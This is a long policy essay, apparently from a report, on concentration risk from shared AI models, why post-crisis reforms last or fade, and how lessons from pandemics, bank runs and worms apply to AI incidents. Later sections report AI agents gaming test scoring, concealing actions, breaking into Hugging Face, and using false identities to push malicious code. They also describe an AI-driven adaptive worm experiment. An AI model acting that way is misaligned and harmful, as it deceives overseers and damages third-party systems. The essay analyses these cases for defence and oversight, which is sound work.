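AI models could become as widely relied on as Microsoft's email service. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that banks increasingly depend on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all those named. Banks may depend on the same model without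 knowing it. A bank that buys fraud detection, customer service and document checking from three companies still depends on a single model supplier if all three use the same model.

Customers have already suddenly lost access to shared models. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and the government lifted the order only after 18 days. Extra servers would not have helped, since the cause was legal. A bank that relied on these models could have kept working only if it had another company's model, an open-weight model on its own machines, or enough trained staff.

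A model that stays online but gives wrong answers may be more dangerous than one that goes offline, because the failure triggers no alert. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering and too ready to endorse users' doubtful ideas. The company's tests had looked good. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later and finished in about a day, which shows that central control can help fix a fault as well as spread it. That August, several faults lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude. The company took weeks to find them all, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and still did well in tests.

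The British Post Office scandal shows how long people can trust a shared system that makes mistakes. From 1999, Horizon, a faulty accounting system that did not use AI, wrongly showed money missing from branches across the country. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches. Many of them had been told that nobody else had such problems. The system stayed online throughout, and courts accepted its errors as evidence against the people who complained about them.

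Banks often catch errors by having more than one reviewer check a decision, which works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 5 percent of payments and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. If all three use one model and make the same errors, the majority is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the errors are harder to doubt because the reviewers agree. A criminal with a forged document that the model accepts could use it at every bank that uses the model.

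Buying from different developers reduces this problem but may not remove it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Test questions are only a rough guide to how models perform in payments or lending, but a regulator should not assume that models from three developers will make errors independently.

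Shared errors can also move markets. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed funds took more than a year. The IMF warned that the AI-driven funds might sell together in a panic. If ten funds use one model and it wrongly rates a bond as risky, their combined sales can push down the bond's price, and the fall then seems to confirm the rating.

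When a model used by public agencies fails, it harms people who have no alternative. Someone wrongly refused by one bank can normally try another, but if every benefits office uses the same model, an applicant will get the same wrong answer at all of them. An appeal helps only if the person hearing it does not also consult that model.

The FSB recommends that regulators first fill gaps in what they know about firms' use of AI, and DORA's registers offer a starting point if firms record which model and version each service uses. Banks and agencies could also run a fixed set of cases with known answers every day and tell one another about sudden changes in the results. They could keep the previous version available so they could switch back without waiting for the developer. These tests would detect changes in a model but miss errors it had from the beginning. To find those errors, people would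 have to keep deciding a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer. This costs money every year, but it also keeps them able to do the work if the model becomes unavailable.

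## Why inquiries and reforms last or fade

After a disaster, governments often follow an inquiry's advice and adopt safeguards, such as spare masks or staff who can work without computers, but then fail to maintain them. The safeguards that last usually have someone with the power, money and motivation to look after them.

### From recommendation to practice

An inquiry's recommendation protects people only if it gets through five steps. The inquiry has to propose a remedy for a real weakness. The government has to accept the remedy, pay for it and put somebody in charge of it. Later, someone has to check that it works. If a recommendation has an independent 80 percent chance at each step, its chance of getting through all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

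A government that accepts an inquiry's recommendation in principle usually agrees with its aim without promising to do what the inquiry proposed. In July 2026, New Zealand's government announced that it had accepted all 63 recommendations of its royal commission on COVID-19 "in some form". The New Zealand Government's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) shows that it accepted 21 in full, 36 in principle and six in part. Some of its promises are specific enough to check, such as publishing, within five working days, the advice behind any major pandemic decision that affects people's rights.

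Recommendations can also fail even when officials sincerely accept them. After Exercise Cygnus, British officials lost time to Brexit preparations, and after Crimson Contagion the US health department still needed money and powers that only Congress could give.

Britain has recently improved the last step, checking. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks what the government has done about each recommendation. The Cabinet Office was still updating the page in November 2026. But the government is tracking its own progress, as it did after Cygnus, when officials marked some unfinished work complete. An outside body with the right to inspect the work would be a better judge.

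### Five attempts to learn from a crisis

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, with five Republican and five Democratic members. The members reported unanimously in July 2004 and made 41 recommendations. Within five months, Congress passed a law that created a Director of National Intelligence and a permanent counterterrorism centre. After the Commission closed, its members raised private money to keep checking whether the government was carrying out the recommendations. In December 2005 they gave it one A minus, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds and five Fs, and marked two recommendations incomplete. One of the Fs was for failing to provide enough radio frequencies for emergency services, which had struggled to communicate during the attacks.

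The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was much less united. Democratic leaders chose six of its members and Republican leaders chose four, and all four Republicans dissented from its January 2011 report. The majority concluded that the crisis had been avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and risk management, while one dissenter mainly blamed government housing policy. The report came too late to shape the main American reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed six months earlier.

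The United States never created a national commission on COVID-19. Shostack and Dykstra recount that a group of academics, executives and former officials met to prepare for one modelled on the 9/11 Commission. The group published a book in 2023 instead. A private group can interview willing witnesses but cannot compel anyone to provide documents. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives had that power, but in December 2024 its Republican and Democratic members issued separate reports.

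The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is far larger. According to the Institute for Government's *The UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, the Inquiry formally began in June 2022 and should finish in the first half of 2027, about seven years after the first lockdown. It can compel people to hand over documents and give evidence under oath, and it won a court case when the Cabinet Office tried to withhold unredacted messages. It reports on each of its ten subjects separately, so the government can act before the Inquiry ends. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* lists the first five reports, published between July 2024 and July 2026. The government replied to the reports on health care and on vaccines about six months after each was published.

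The Inquiry had spent £203.9 million by the end of 2025, about half of it on its own lawyers. Government departments had spent another £111 million responding to it by September 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). The combined £315 million is a lot for an inquiry, but it is less than 4 percent of what the health department wrote down on protective equipment in a single year.

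Delay is probably the more serious drawback. Sweden's commission published its final report in February 2022, four months before the British inquiry formally began. The British report on testing came out more than six years after the country had run short of tests, and after the government had published a new pandemic strategy. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, the inquiry blamed a lack of planning and a failure to use existing laboratories. South Korea, by contrast, changed its testing rules soon after its MERS outbreak, in time for the next emergency. Still, a slow inquiry can test disputed evidence more thoroughly, and the British one also collected over 58,000 accounts from the public.

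A standing board can start much sooner. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security set up in February 2022, brought together officials and private security experts to review major cyber incidents. It finished its first review, of the Log4j flaw, seven months after the flaw was disclosed. In 2024 the board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email. But it had no power to compel evidence, and no law protected its members or its budget. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. The board still had no members during the outages of November 2026.

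| Inquiry | Time from crisis to report | Could compel evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Almost 3 years | Yes | A major law within five months |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | 28 months after Lehman failed | Yes | The main reform had already passed |
| US national COVID-19 commission | Never created | – | Separate partisan reports in the House |
| UK Covid-19 Inquiry | 4 to 7 years after the first lockdown | Yes | Formal replies and a public dashboard |
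| Cyber Safety Review Board | 7 months for its first review | No | Members dismissed in January 2025 |

The 9/11 Commission probably had the most influence of the five. Its report was unanimous, which made it hard for either party to dismiss, and its members kept pressing for reform afterwards. It also benefited from persistent lobbying by victims' families and a presidential election a few months after it reported, and few inquiries can count on either.

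### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparedness because it wins them no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this with data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential elections in American counties from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, including payments to farmers who had lost crops, and $195 million on preparedness, including flood defences and emergency planning.

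Healy and Malhotra first estimated how much damage preparedness spending prevented by comparing each county with itself over time and controlling for nationwide changes. A 1 percent increase in spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Average damage per cycle was $47.0 billion, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. The additional spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.

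The benefits continue after that but shrink, because defences wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent depreciation a year, Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness is worth about $15 in total. The 95 percent confidence interval implied by their results is wide, from roughly $1.60 to $13 for a single cycle. They also note that the figure is an average, so the next dollar would probably prevent less if governments had already paid for the most urgent projects.

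Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not shared benefits such as clearing debris.

Part of the gap between relief and preparedness may therefore reflect who received the money. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such payments. Presidents may also have sent relief to places where they were already gaining support. Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote, but this could not fully rule out that possibility.

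Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results do not show what voters want. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would prioritize prevention over relief and 20 percent would prioritize relief. People still leaned towards prevention after reading arguments for relief. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Supporting prevention in a survey is easier than changing one's vote because of it, but the ballot results suggest that these opinions are real.

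Both findings can be true if voters want preparedness but rarely learn who provided it. Relief arrives while journalists are covering the disaster, but few people hear about a flood that a new barrier prevented. A study summarised in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) likewise attributes opposition to such spending to a lack of information rather than a lack of experience with disasters. Publicity might therefore help. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for highly visible local preparedness work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra caution that something else may explain the difference.

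### Panic and neglect

Disasters can make preparedness popular for a while. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, whom Wilkinson and colleagues cite, studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. They draw attention to a problem and give people who already wanted a reform a much better chance of getting it. Birkland found that earthquakes prompted more policy discussion than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety and had proposals ready.

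A disaster can build support for reform, but public attention then fades. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Experts had warned about the state's levees before Katrina, but the state had not acted on that scale. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2 percent of voters named them as their top concern by mid-2008. The questions differed, and some repairs had been completed in the meantime, so the real drop in concern was probably smaller.

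Health officials call the same pattern a cycle of panic and neglect. After the 2001 terrorist attacks and anthrax letters, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in 2002. By 2019 the annual amount had fallen to $675 million, before adjusting for inflation. Congress spent heavily again during COVID-19, then took back about $27 billion of unspent pandemic money in 2023. Departments cannot build lasting capacity this way because staff hired with temporary funds leave when the money runs out.

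### Reforms that lasted and reforms that shrank

Bank capital rules have lasted better. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Before 2008, international rules let a bank with $100 of loans of ordinary risk hold as little as $2 in common shares. Basel III, the standards that regulators agreed in 2010, raised the minimum to $4.50 and added a buffer of $2.50. A $5 loss would make a bank with $2 of capital insolvent but leave a bank with $7 with $2. The largest banks need more capital. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how a bank's score on measures of its importance automatically triggers stricter requirements, so no official has to decide when to impose them.

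Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also lasted. It opened in October 2016, seven months before the WannaCry attack strengthened the case for it. Its staff handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025. That regular work keeps them in practice and lets ministers see what they are paying for.

The Dodd-Frank Act's stricter rules for medium-sized American banks did not last. The act required closer supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, when the economy was growing and Lehman had failed almost ten years earlier, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Supporters argued that the rules were too expensive for banks that posed little danger to the financial system. The Federal Reserve could still apply some of the rules to banks with over $100 billion, but it loosened those too in 2019.

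Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the changes had weakened supervision. But stricter stress tests might not have revealed the bank's losses from rising interest rates, because the official scenarios at the time assumed rates would fall.

| Reform | Permanent body | Source of money | Regular use or testing | Result |
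|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III capital rules | Yes | Banks | Yes | Largely in force |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Yes | Government | Yes | Still operating |
| Stricter rules for medium-sized US banks | Yes | Banks | Yes | Loosened in 2018 |
| US grants for health emergencies | Yes | Annual vote in Congress | Occasional | Shrank after 2002 |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | No | No separate budget | Three reviews | Emptied in 2025 |

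A permanent body and regular use seem to help a reform last, but they were not enough for the rules on medium-sized banks, even with the industry paying. When an industry bears the cost, a reform avoids yearly arguments over public money, but the industry also has a strong reason to lobby against it. Large banks lobby too. In 2023, American regulators proposed a final set of Basel rules that would have raised large banks' capital by about 16 percent. A year later, after fierce opposition from the industry, they announced plans to cut the increase roughly in half.

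An international agreement may explain part of the difference. The Basel standards cover internationally active banks, and foreign regulators notice when a country falls below the standards. The United States could loosen its rules for medium-sized domestic banks without breaking that agreement. This explanation is plausible, but there are too few examples to confirm it.

### Whether a crisis could open the way to AI governance

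Wilkinson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, that international institutions cannot enforce rules, and that companies know more than the governments trying to regulate them. In their view, better summits will not change this, but a severe AI crisis might make inaction so damaging that governments finally agree. Although they do not want such a crisis, they want governments to prepare for one, partly by drafting agreements in advance. American negotiators, for example, drafted a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted it in 2016.

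In one account, the response to the 2008 crisis succeeded because of four conditions: the crisis harmed all the major economies, suitable institutions already existed, officials shared an understanding of the problem, and a few people had the authority to act quickly. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain for similar reasons, but to little international change because no international institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 had the necessary scale and urgency but did not meet all four conditions, because governments disputed its origin, experts became politically controversial and WHO was weak.

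The three cases fit this account less neatly than it suggests:

- Symmetric harm: The 2008 crisis was quite uneven. China's economy grew by over 9 percent in 2009, and no large Canadian bank failed. COVID-19 reached practically every country, yet governments competed for vaccines.
- Existing institutions: WHO was over 70 years old in 2020 and already had binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The Financial Stability Board cannot force its members to act either. What counted in 2008 was that central banks had money and legal powers of their own.
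- Shared understanding: Officials in 2008 did not know who would bear the losses, and the official American inquiry later split over the causes. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act anyway.
- Concentrated authority: This helps to explain the rescues of 2008, but many governments also took sweeping powers during COVID-19. Those powers stopped at their borders.

Wilkinson and colleagues also credit WannaCry with clarifying that states should not attack critical services such as hospitals. United Nations experts had already agreed on norms like this in 2015. The clearer norms did not deter NotPetya, which came less than seven weeks after WannaCry.

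Three cases are too few to test four conditions, because each condition can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and several explanations will always fit. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention more briefly, is mainly evidence that existing institutions matter. Its harm was very uneven, and Soviet officials at first concealed it. But governments could negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and within five months they had adopted treaties on early warning and emergency help. Of the four conditions, existing institutions therefore have the best support, provided they have useful powers or a draft ready.

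Another objection is that frightened legislators write bad laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and the government later relied on one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014, an official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises do not reliably produce good governance, and note that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules written after 2008. Narrow laws drafted in advance, with expiry dates, would reduce these dangers.

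Waiting for a crisis is also risky, since the first one may do irreparable harm. Their argument supports having proposals ready, but it gives little reason to stop trying to pass modest rules now.

### Who investigates AI incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own agents' break-ins. METR published an outside account of the attack on Hugging Face, but METR had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records. The public has therefore relied mostly on what developers found and chose to share.

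The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and, in some cases, access to the models. American regulators and congressional committees can also compel evidence. But a regulator usually has to decide whether a company broke the law, which gives the company's staff a reason to say as little as possible.

For this reason, some researchers favour a standing board modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft crashes and other transport accidents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board along these lines in 2017. The NTSB can compel evidence but does not write rules or punish anyone. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical staff to help with investigations, but the NTSB controls the conclusions. The law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits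 for damages. The transport department has to reply within 90 days to any recommendation the NTSB sends it.

Crash investigators can examine wreckage, but an AI developer can delete an agent's records or replace the model before anyone outside has seen them. An AI board would therefore need the power to make developers preserve those records and the exact version of the model as soon as they suspect an incident. It would also need secure facilities to examine them, because a leak could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. Since agents cause many small incidents, the board would have to choose to investigate the few it could learn the most from.

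The Cyber Safety Review Board shows that an AI board would also need its own budget, permanent staff and members with fixed terms. Congress could provide all three instead of leaving them to a department. Fixed terms do not fully protect members, since President Trump dismissed a member of the NTSB in 2025. A levy on large developers could fund the board, at a rate set by law so that they could not threaten to withdraw the money during an investigation. The NTSB costs about $140 million a year, which would be a small expense for companies with revenues in the tens of billions.

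## Where the comparisons with AI fail

Crash investigators can usually expect another aircraft of the same type to behave much like the first, but an AI system may behave differently each time. Most lessons from pandemics, bank runs and computer worms also depend on features of those crises, only some of which AI shocks share.

| Feature | Pandemic | Bank run | Computer worm | AI shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
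| Speed | Doubles in days, lasts for years | Hours to days | Seconds to days | Minutes for some attacks, years for job losses |
| Does the cause adapt to the response? | Only by mutation and selection | Depositors react to every announcement | The code is usually fixed, but its author can release a new version | Attackers adapt; agents may try another route |
| Visibility | Poor until people fall ill | Withdrawals are obvious, a bank's losses are not | Obvious if it locks files, otherwise poor | Obvious for an outage, poor for a stray agent or a wrong answer |
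| Can anyone recall it? | No | A believable guarantee can end it | Rarely, as with WannaCry's kill switch | Yes for a hosted model, no for an open-weight one |
| Who holds the means of response? | Governments, health services, drug makers | Central banks and finance ministries | Software makers, network operators, researchers | Mostly developers and cloud companies |
| How fast does the threat change? | New variants over months | New financial products over years | New versions in days or weeks | New models every few months, new tactics within hours |

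The last column, which covers AI shocks, is the least uniform because such a shock can be anything from a computer worm to mass redundancies. A day's delay in responding to a worm could be disastrous, since the harm keeps doubling, but it would hardly matter for job losses that build up over a year.

### Causes that react to the response

A virus changes through copying errors, without foresight. Most errors do nothing or make the virus worse at spreading, but a few help it spread under current conditions. Once many people had some immunity to the original coronavirus, variants that could partly evade that immunity, such as Omicron, infected more people and became dominant. This process depends on huge numbers of infections and usually takes months, during which laboratories can follow it by sequencing samples.

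A human attacker can deliberately change tactics within hours. Conficker's author, for example, released a new version after defenders blocked the web addresses the old one used.

AI agents can also adapt during a single incident. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* describes how OpenAI's agents behaved before they attacked Hugging Face. Some of their test tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the evaluation. Some agents tried to interfere with the scoring, and others explored ways to conceal part of what they were doing. Their training can explain this without assuming that they had desires of their own. Developers train agents to keep working on a task when one approach fails, so an agent blocked by a security barrier may simply try another approach.

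Crises differ in what responders can safely announce. Health officials could publish every detail of their COVID-19 rules without helping the virus spread. Central bankers want their guarantees widely publicised, because a guarantee stops a run only if depositors hear of it. But defenders who publish exactly which traffic they are blocking may help an attacker get around the block.

A barrier that has stopped the same attack 100 times will probably stop it again. But if an AI agent tries something different each time, 100 failures are much weaker evidence that the next attempt will fail.

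### Plans that go out of date

Britain kept its 2011 influenza strategy for 15 years. The strategy was inadequate, but influenza itself had changed little. AI planners have much less time because AI changes faster. Anthropic alone released three versions of its restricted Mythos model between April and September 2026, and a plan based on what the first could do might already have been wrong for the third.

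Official methods for ranking risks work poorly when a danger's timing or likelihood is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk rated less likely than once in 100,000 years. A danger that nobody can yet date or assign a probability to may therefore get no plan at all.

Under an "if-then commitment", a developer or government decides in advance what it will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, without having to predict when that will happen. But developers set their thresholds differently, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Basel's capital rules can trigger automatically because regulators have agreed on how to measure a bank's capital, but they have no comparable measure for AI models yet.

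### Recalling a model

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers has more control over it than a health minister has over a virus. The developer can suspend one customer, switch off one function, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model entirely.

Withdrawing a model is costly for everyone who depends on it. Suppose withdrawal would cost hospitals, banks and other customers $50 million a day, and would prevent $200 million a day of damage if an attacker is relying on the model. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if officials think there is more than a 25 percent chance that an attacker is relying on it. If suspending the attacker's account would work equally well, officials should do that instead. Developers therefore need to build and test controls beforehand that can cut off some users without affecting the rest. The US order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's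 models cut off Americans too because there was no such control.

Withdrawing an AI model stops only its future use. It does not delete a worm the model has already helped to write, or recover a password an agent has stolen.

The publisher of an open-weight model has even less control. It can take down its own download page, but people who already have copies can still run them, share them and remove their safeguards. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model, but this would not stop anyone who owns suitable computers. The theft of a hosted model's parameters creates the same problem. In either case, responders have to protect the likely targets, much as they would during an epidemic.

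In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is dangerous to rely on keeping powerful models in a few hands. They argue that this approach fails as soon as somebody leaks a model or a rival trains an equivalent, and that it leaves many applications dependent on the same few models, so that one weakness affects them all. The June shutdown gives this argument some support, because it did not affect anyone running an open-weight model.

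Even so, being able to recall a model is useful for a while. Open-weight models lag some months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, so withdrawing a hosted model could keep its abilities from most attackers while defenders install patches.

### Why isolating one machine may not be enough

ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents identified several points at which ordinary incident response may fail. More than 400 people from government, industry and research took part.

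Responders to a conventional attack often begin by disconnecting the infected computer. This may not stop an autonomous agent, which can work through many tools and online services. Suppose a company's agent runs on one server but has login credentials for the company's email, code and cloud accounts. Disconnecting the server stops that copy, but if the agent has already started a second copy on a cloud account, the second copy can continue with the same credentials. The responders have to revoke every credential, which requires knowing what the agent could use. The workshop's participants wanted more work on "authorization-scoped containment", which means cutting off what an agent is permitted to do wherever it is running.

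Hugging Face had to do something similar after the July attack. It replaced every access token and rebuilt the affected groups of servers from scratch, according to Mint's opinion article *Agentic AI can be given access to digital public infrastructure*. This took much more work than unplugging a machine, but every step was a standard security measure. The TechRadar column on victims criticizes the federal guidance published in October for telling developers to monitor the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but leaving out the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. That criticism fits the workshop's findings.

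AI incidents are also harder to reproduce. Marcus Hutchins could run WannaCry repeatedly on a test machine and find out what made it stop. An AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so an investigator who repeats a test may see nothing unusual. If a harmful action occurs in 1 percent of runs, an investigator needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Logs from the original incident are therefore much more important than they were for WannaCry.

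Those logs often belong to other companies. Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold some of the records and the means of repair, so the workshop's participants recommended contracts that guarantee notification, audit rights and access to evidence. MeriTalk reported that the participants also recognised a conflict, because records of prompts and outputs may contain sensitive information that a company would rather not keep or share.

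NIST's report on the workshop warns that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. The evidence is mostly professional opinion, because nobody at the workshop compared the procedures experimentally. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide but has set no deadline.

### When a cyber event is like a pandemic

Shostack and Dykstra make the most careful attempt to connect pandemics with computer emergencies. They count an event as pandemic-scale if it changes the behaviour of every member of a large group for a month or more, or if it violates a long-standing assumption. A large number of victims is not enough by itself. Data breaches have grown, yet most customers of the affected companies do not change their behaviour.

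The change must also involve more than following a set of instructions once, so Shostack and Dykstra exclude the CrowdStrike outage despite its size. A serious flaw in Bluetooth might qualify if people had to stop using wireless devices for weeks. Permanent damage to hardware that factories would need months to replace, or the failure of a major encryption method, might also qualify. The malware Shostack and Dykstra have in mind would be new, highly transmissible, seriously harmful and quick to spread worldwide.

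None of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 forced a large group to change its behaviour for a month. The attack on Hugging Face could arguably qualify under the other half of the definition, since responders have long assumed that a person is behind an intrusion. This suggests the definition is too loose. Shostack and Dykstra set out to describe events that happen every few decades, but they note that encryption failures and new families of software flaws appear every few years.

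The comparison between computer infections and human disease has limits. Disease endangers the people who care for its victims, while a technician repairing a computer is in no physical danger. People who recover may become immune, at least until the pathogen mutates. Human recovery can also be partial, as with Long COVID, whereas in this comparison a computer is effectively either infected or not. Computers, however, are more exposed than people because so many of them are connected by design.

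Some of these contrasts are weaker for AI. A model that gives subtly wrong answers is neither clearly healthy nor clearly infected, and its developer may need weeks to find the fault. In that respect, an AI failure can be more like an illness than a computer worm.

### An AI-enabled worm

The most useful past lessons for defending against an AI-enabled worm are also the most routine. Organisations should install patches, divide their networks into sections and keep a backup offline. WannaCry's kill switch is the part of that attack most likely to mislead planners, because another worm may not have one.

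WannaCry used the same flaw everywhere, so one patch protected any computer that had it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) described an experimental worm, released on an isolated network, that used a language model to choose an attack for each machine. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies kept attacking, and there was no central point that defenders could have shut down. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm copied itself to an average of about 20 of the network's 33 machines across 15 seven-day experiments.

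The variety of attacks matters because a worm that can exploit more flaws can infect more computers. Suppose ten different flaws each remain unpatched on 10 percent of computers. A worm that can exploit only one of them can infect 10 percent of computers, while a worm that can exploit any of the ten can infect 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, if the flaws are distributed independently. The real figure would be lower, because neglected computers tend to lack many patches at once, but installing one urgent patch would still achieve much less than it did in 2017.

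The experiment does not show how such a worm would perform in the real world. The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable, but they also built in containment features and did not try to make the worm stealthy. Dividing the network, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching would still have interrupted its spread.

The worm also spread slowly. It grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average, though it may have spread faster at first. That is slow enough for people to intervene, so Slammer's lesson about automatic defences does not yet apply, though it could apply to a faster successor.

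### An AI-assisted pathogen

Once a pathogen is spreading, its origin makes little difference to a patient. Hospitals would need the same masks, tests and staff, and governments would again have to decide quickly with poor information. The lessons of COVID-19 carry over most directly to this kind of shock. Mengesha and colleagues' pilot supports this, since few of the capabilities they rated were indispensable in the biological scenarios. If one measure failed, others could often take its place.

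Natural outbreaks are a poor guide to how the next one might begin, because it could be deliberate. COVID-19 was first detected in one city, which gave other countries some warning. Attackers could release a pathogen in several places, and might do so again after the first response. Plans that depend on containing a single outbreak would then be inadequate. Police would also need evidence from the same patients and laboratories that doctors were relying on. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the man it believed responsible, so health officials would have to act before knowing who the attacker was.

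Withdrawing the AI model would not help people who were already infected. It might prevent another attack, but only if the attackers still needed the model and did not have their own copy.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against attackers who use AI. They are probably right that each defence would still work, but a country may need more defence if AI leads more people to attempt attacks. Suppose existing controls stop nine in ten serious attempts. With one attempt per decade, an average of one attack would succeed per century. With ten attempts per decade, an average of one would succeed every decade, even though the controls are as effective as before.

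### Agents acting outside their instructions

An incident involving a stray agent resembles both an accident and an attack. The agent's operator normally wants it to stop and can help the victims, as in an accident, but the agent may look for ways around a barrier, as an attacker would. Responders who treat the incident as only one or the other will probably make mistakes.

Many ordinary security lessons still apply to AI. In ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, one security executive says the agents that attacked Hugging Face used 14 of its credentials that they had found exposed online. Another says the agents went from a single foothold to control of a whole group of servers in under 13 hours. Both executives work for security companies, which benefit from such warnings, but companies can replace exposed credentials without understanding how AI behaves.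 Some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models also had a mundane cause. A misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

The XZ backdoor is also a close precedent. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a July test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cyber security challenge. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Supporting tired maintainers would help against this kind of pressure, whether it comes from a person or an agent.

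The institute found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 test runs but no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

Deterrence is the lesson that applies least well to AI. Governments can threaten criminals and hostile states with prosecution or sanctions, but these threats have no obvious effect on an AI agent during a task, so governments have to aim penalties at its developer or operator. Responders can also waste time on their usual search for a motive if they assume that a foreign government must be responsible. The worst mistake would be to treat the incident as closed once one copy of the agent has stopped, when others may still be running.

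### Rapid job losses

Mass displacement of workers by AI would resemble a long recession more than an emergency. Isolating a machine would not contain it, and withdrawing one model would not make firms rehire the people they had replaced. But governments have money, which is the most important means of response. Shostack and Dykstra's idea of a "slow epidemic" fits better than their pandemic-scale event. Their example is phishing, which people gradually adapted to with spam filters and additional login checks.

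The lesson of 2008 that still applies to AI is to continue support for long enough. American employment did not return to its January 2008 level until 2014. Most states normally paid unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, and Congress eventually extended them to as many as 99. RAND recommends an automatic trigger, which could start such extensions without a new vote.

The British furlough scheme of 2020 is a misleading model for dealing with job losses from AI. It cost about £70 billion and supported 11.7 million jobs by paying most of the wages of people who could not work. This made sense for a restaurant that would reopen after a lockdown. If AI has permanently replaced a team of clerks, paying their employer to keep them employed would only delay their search for other work.

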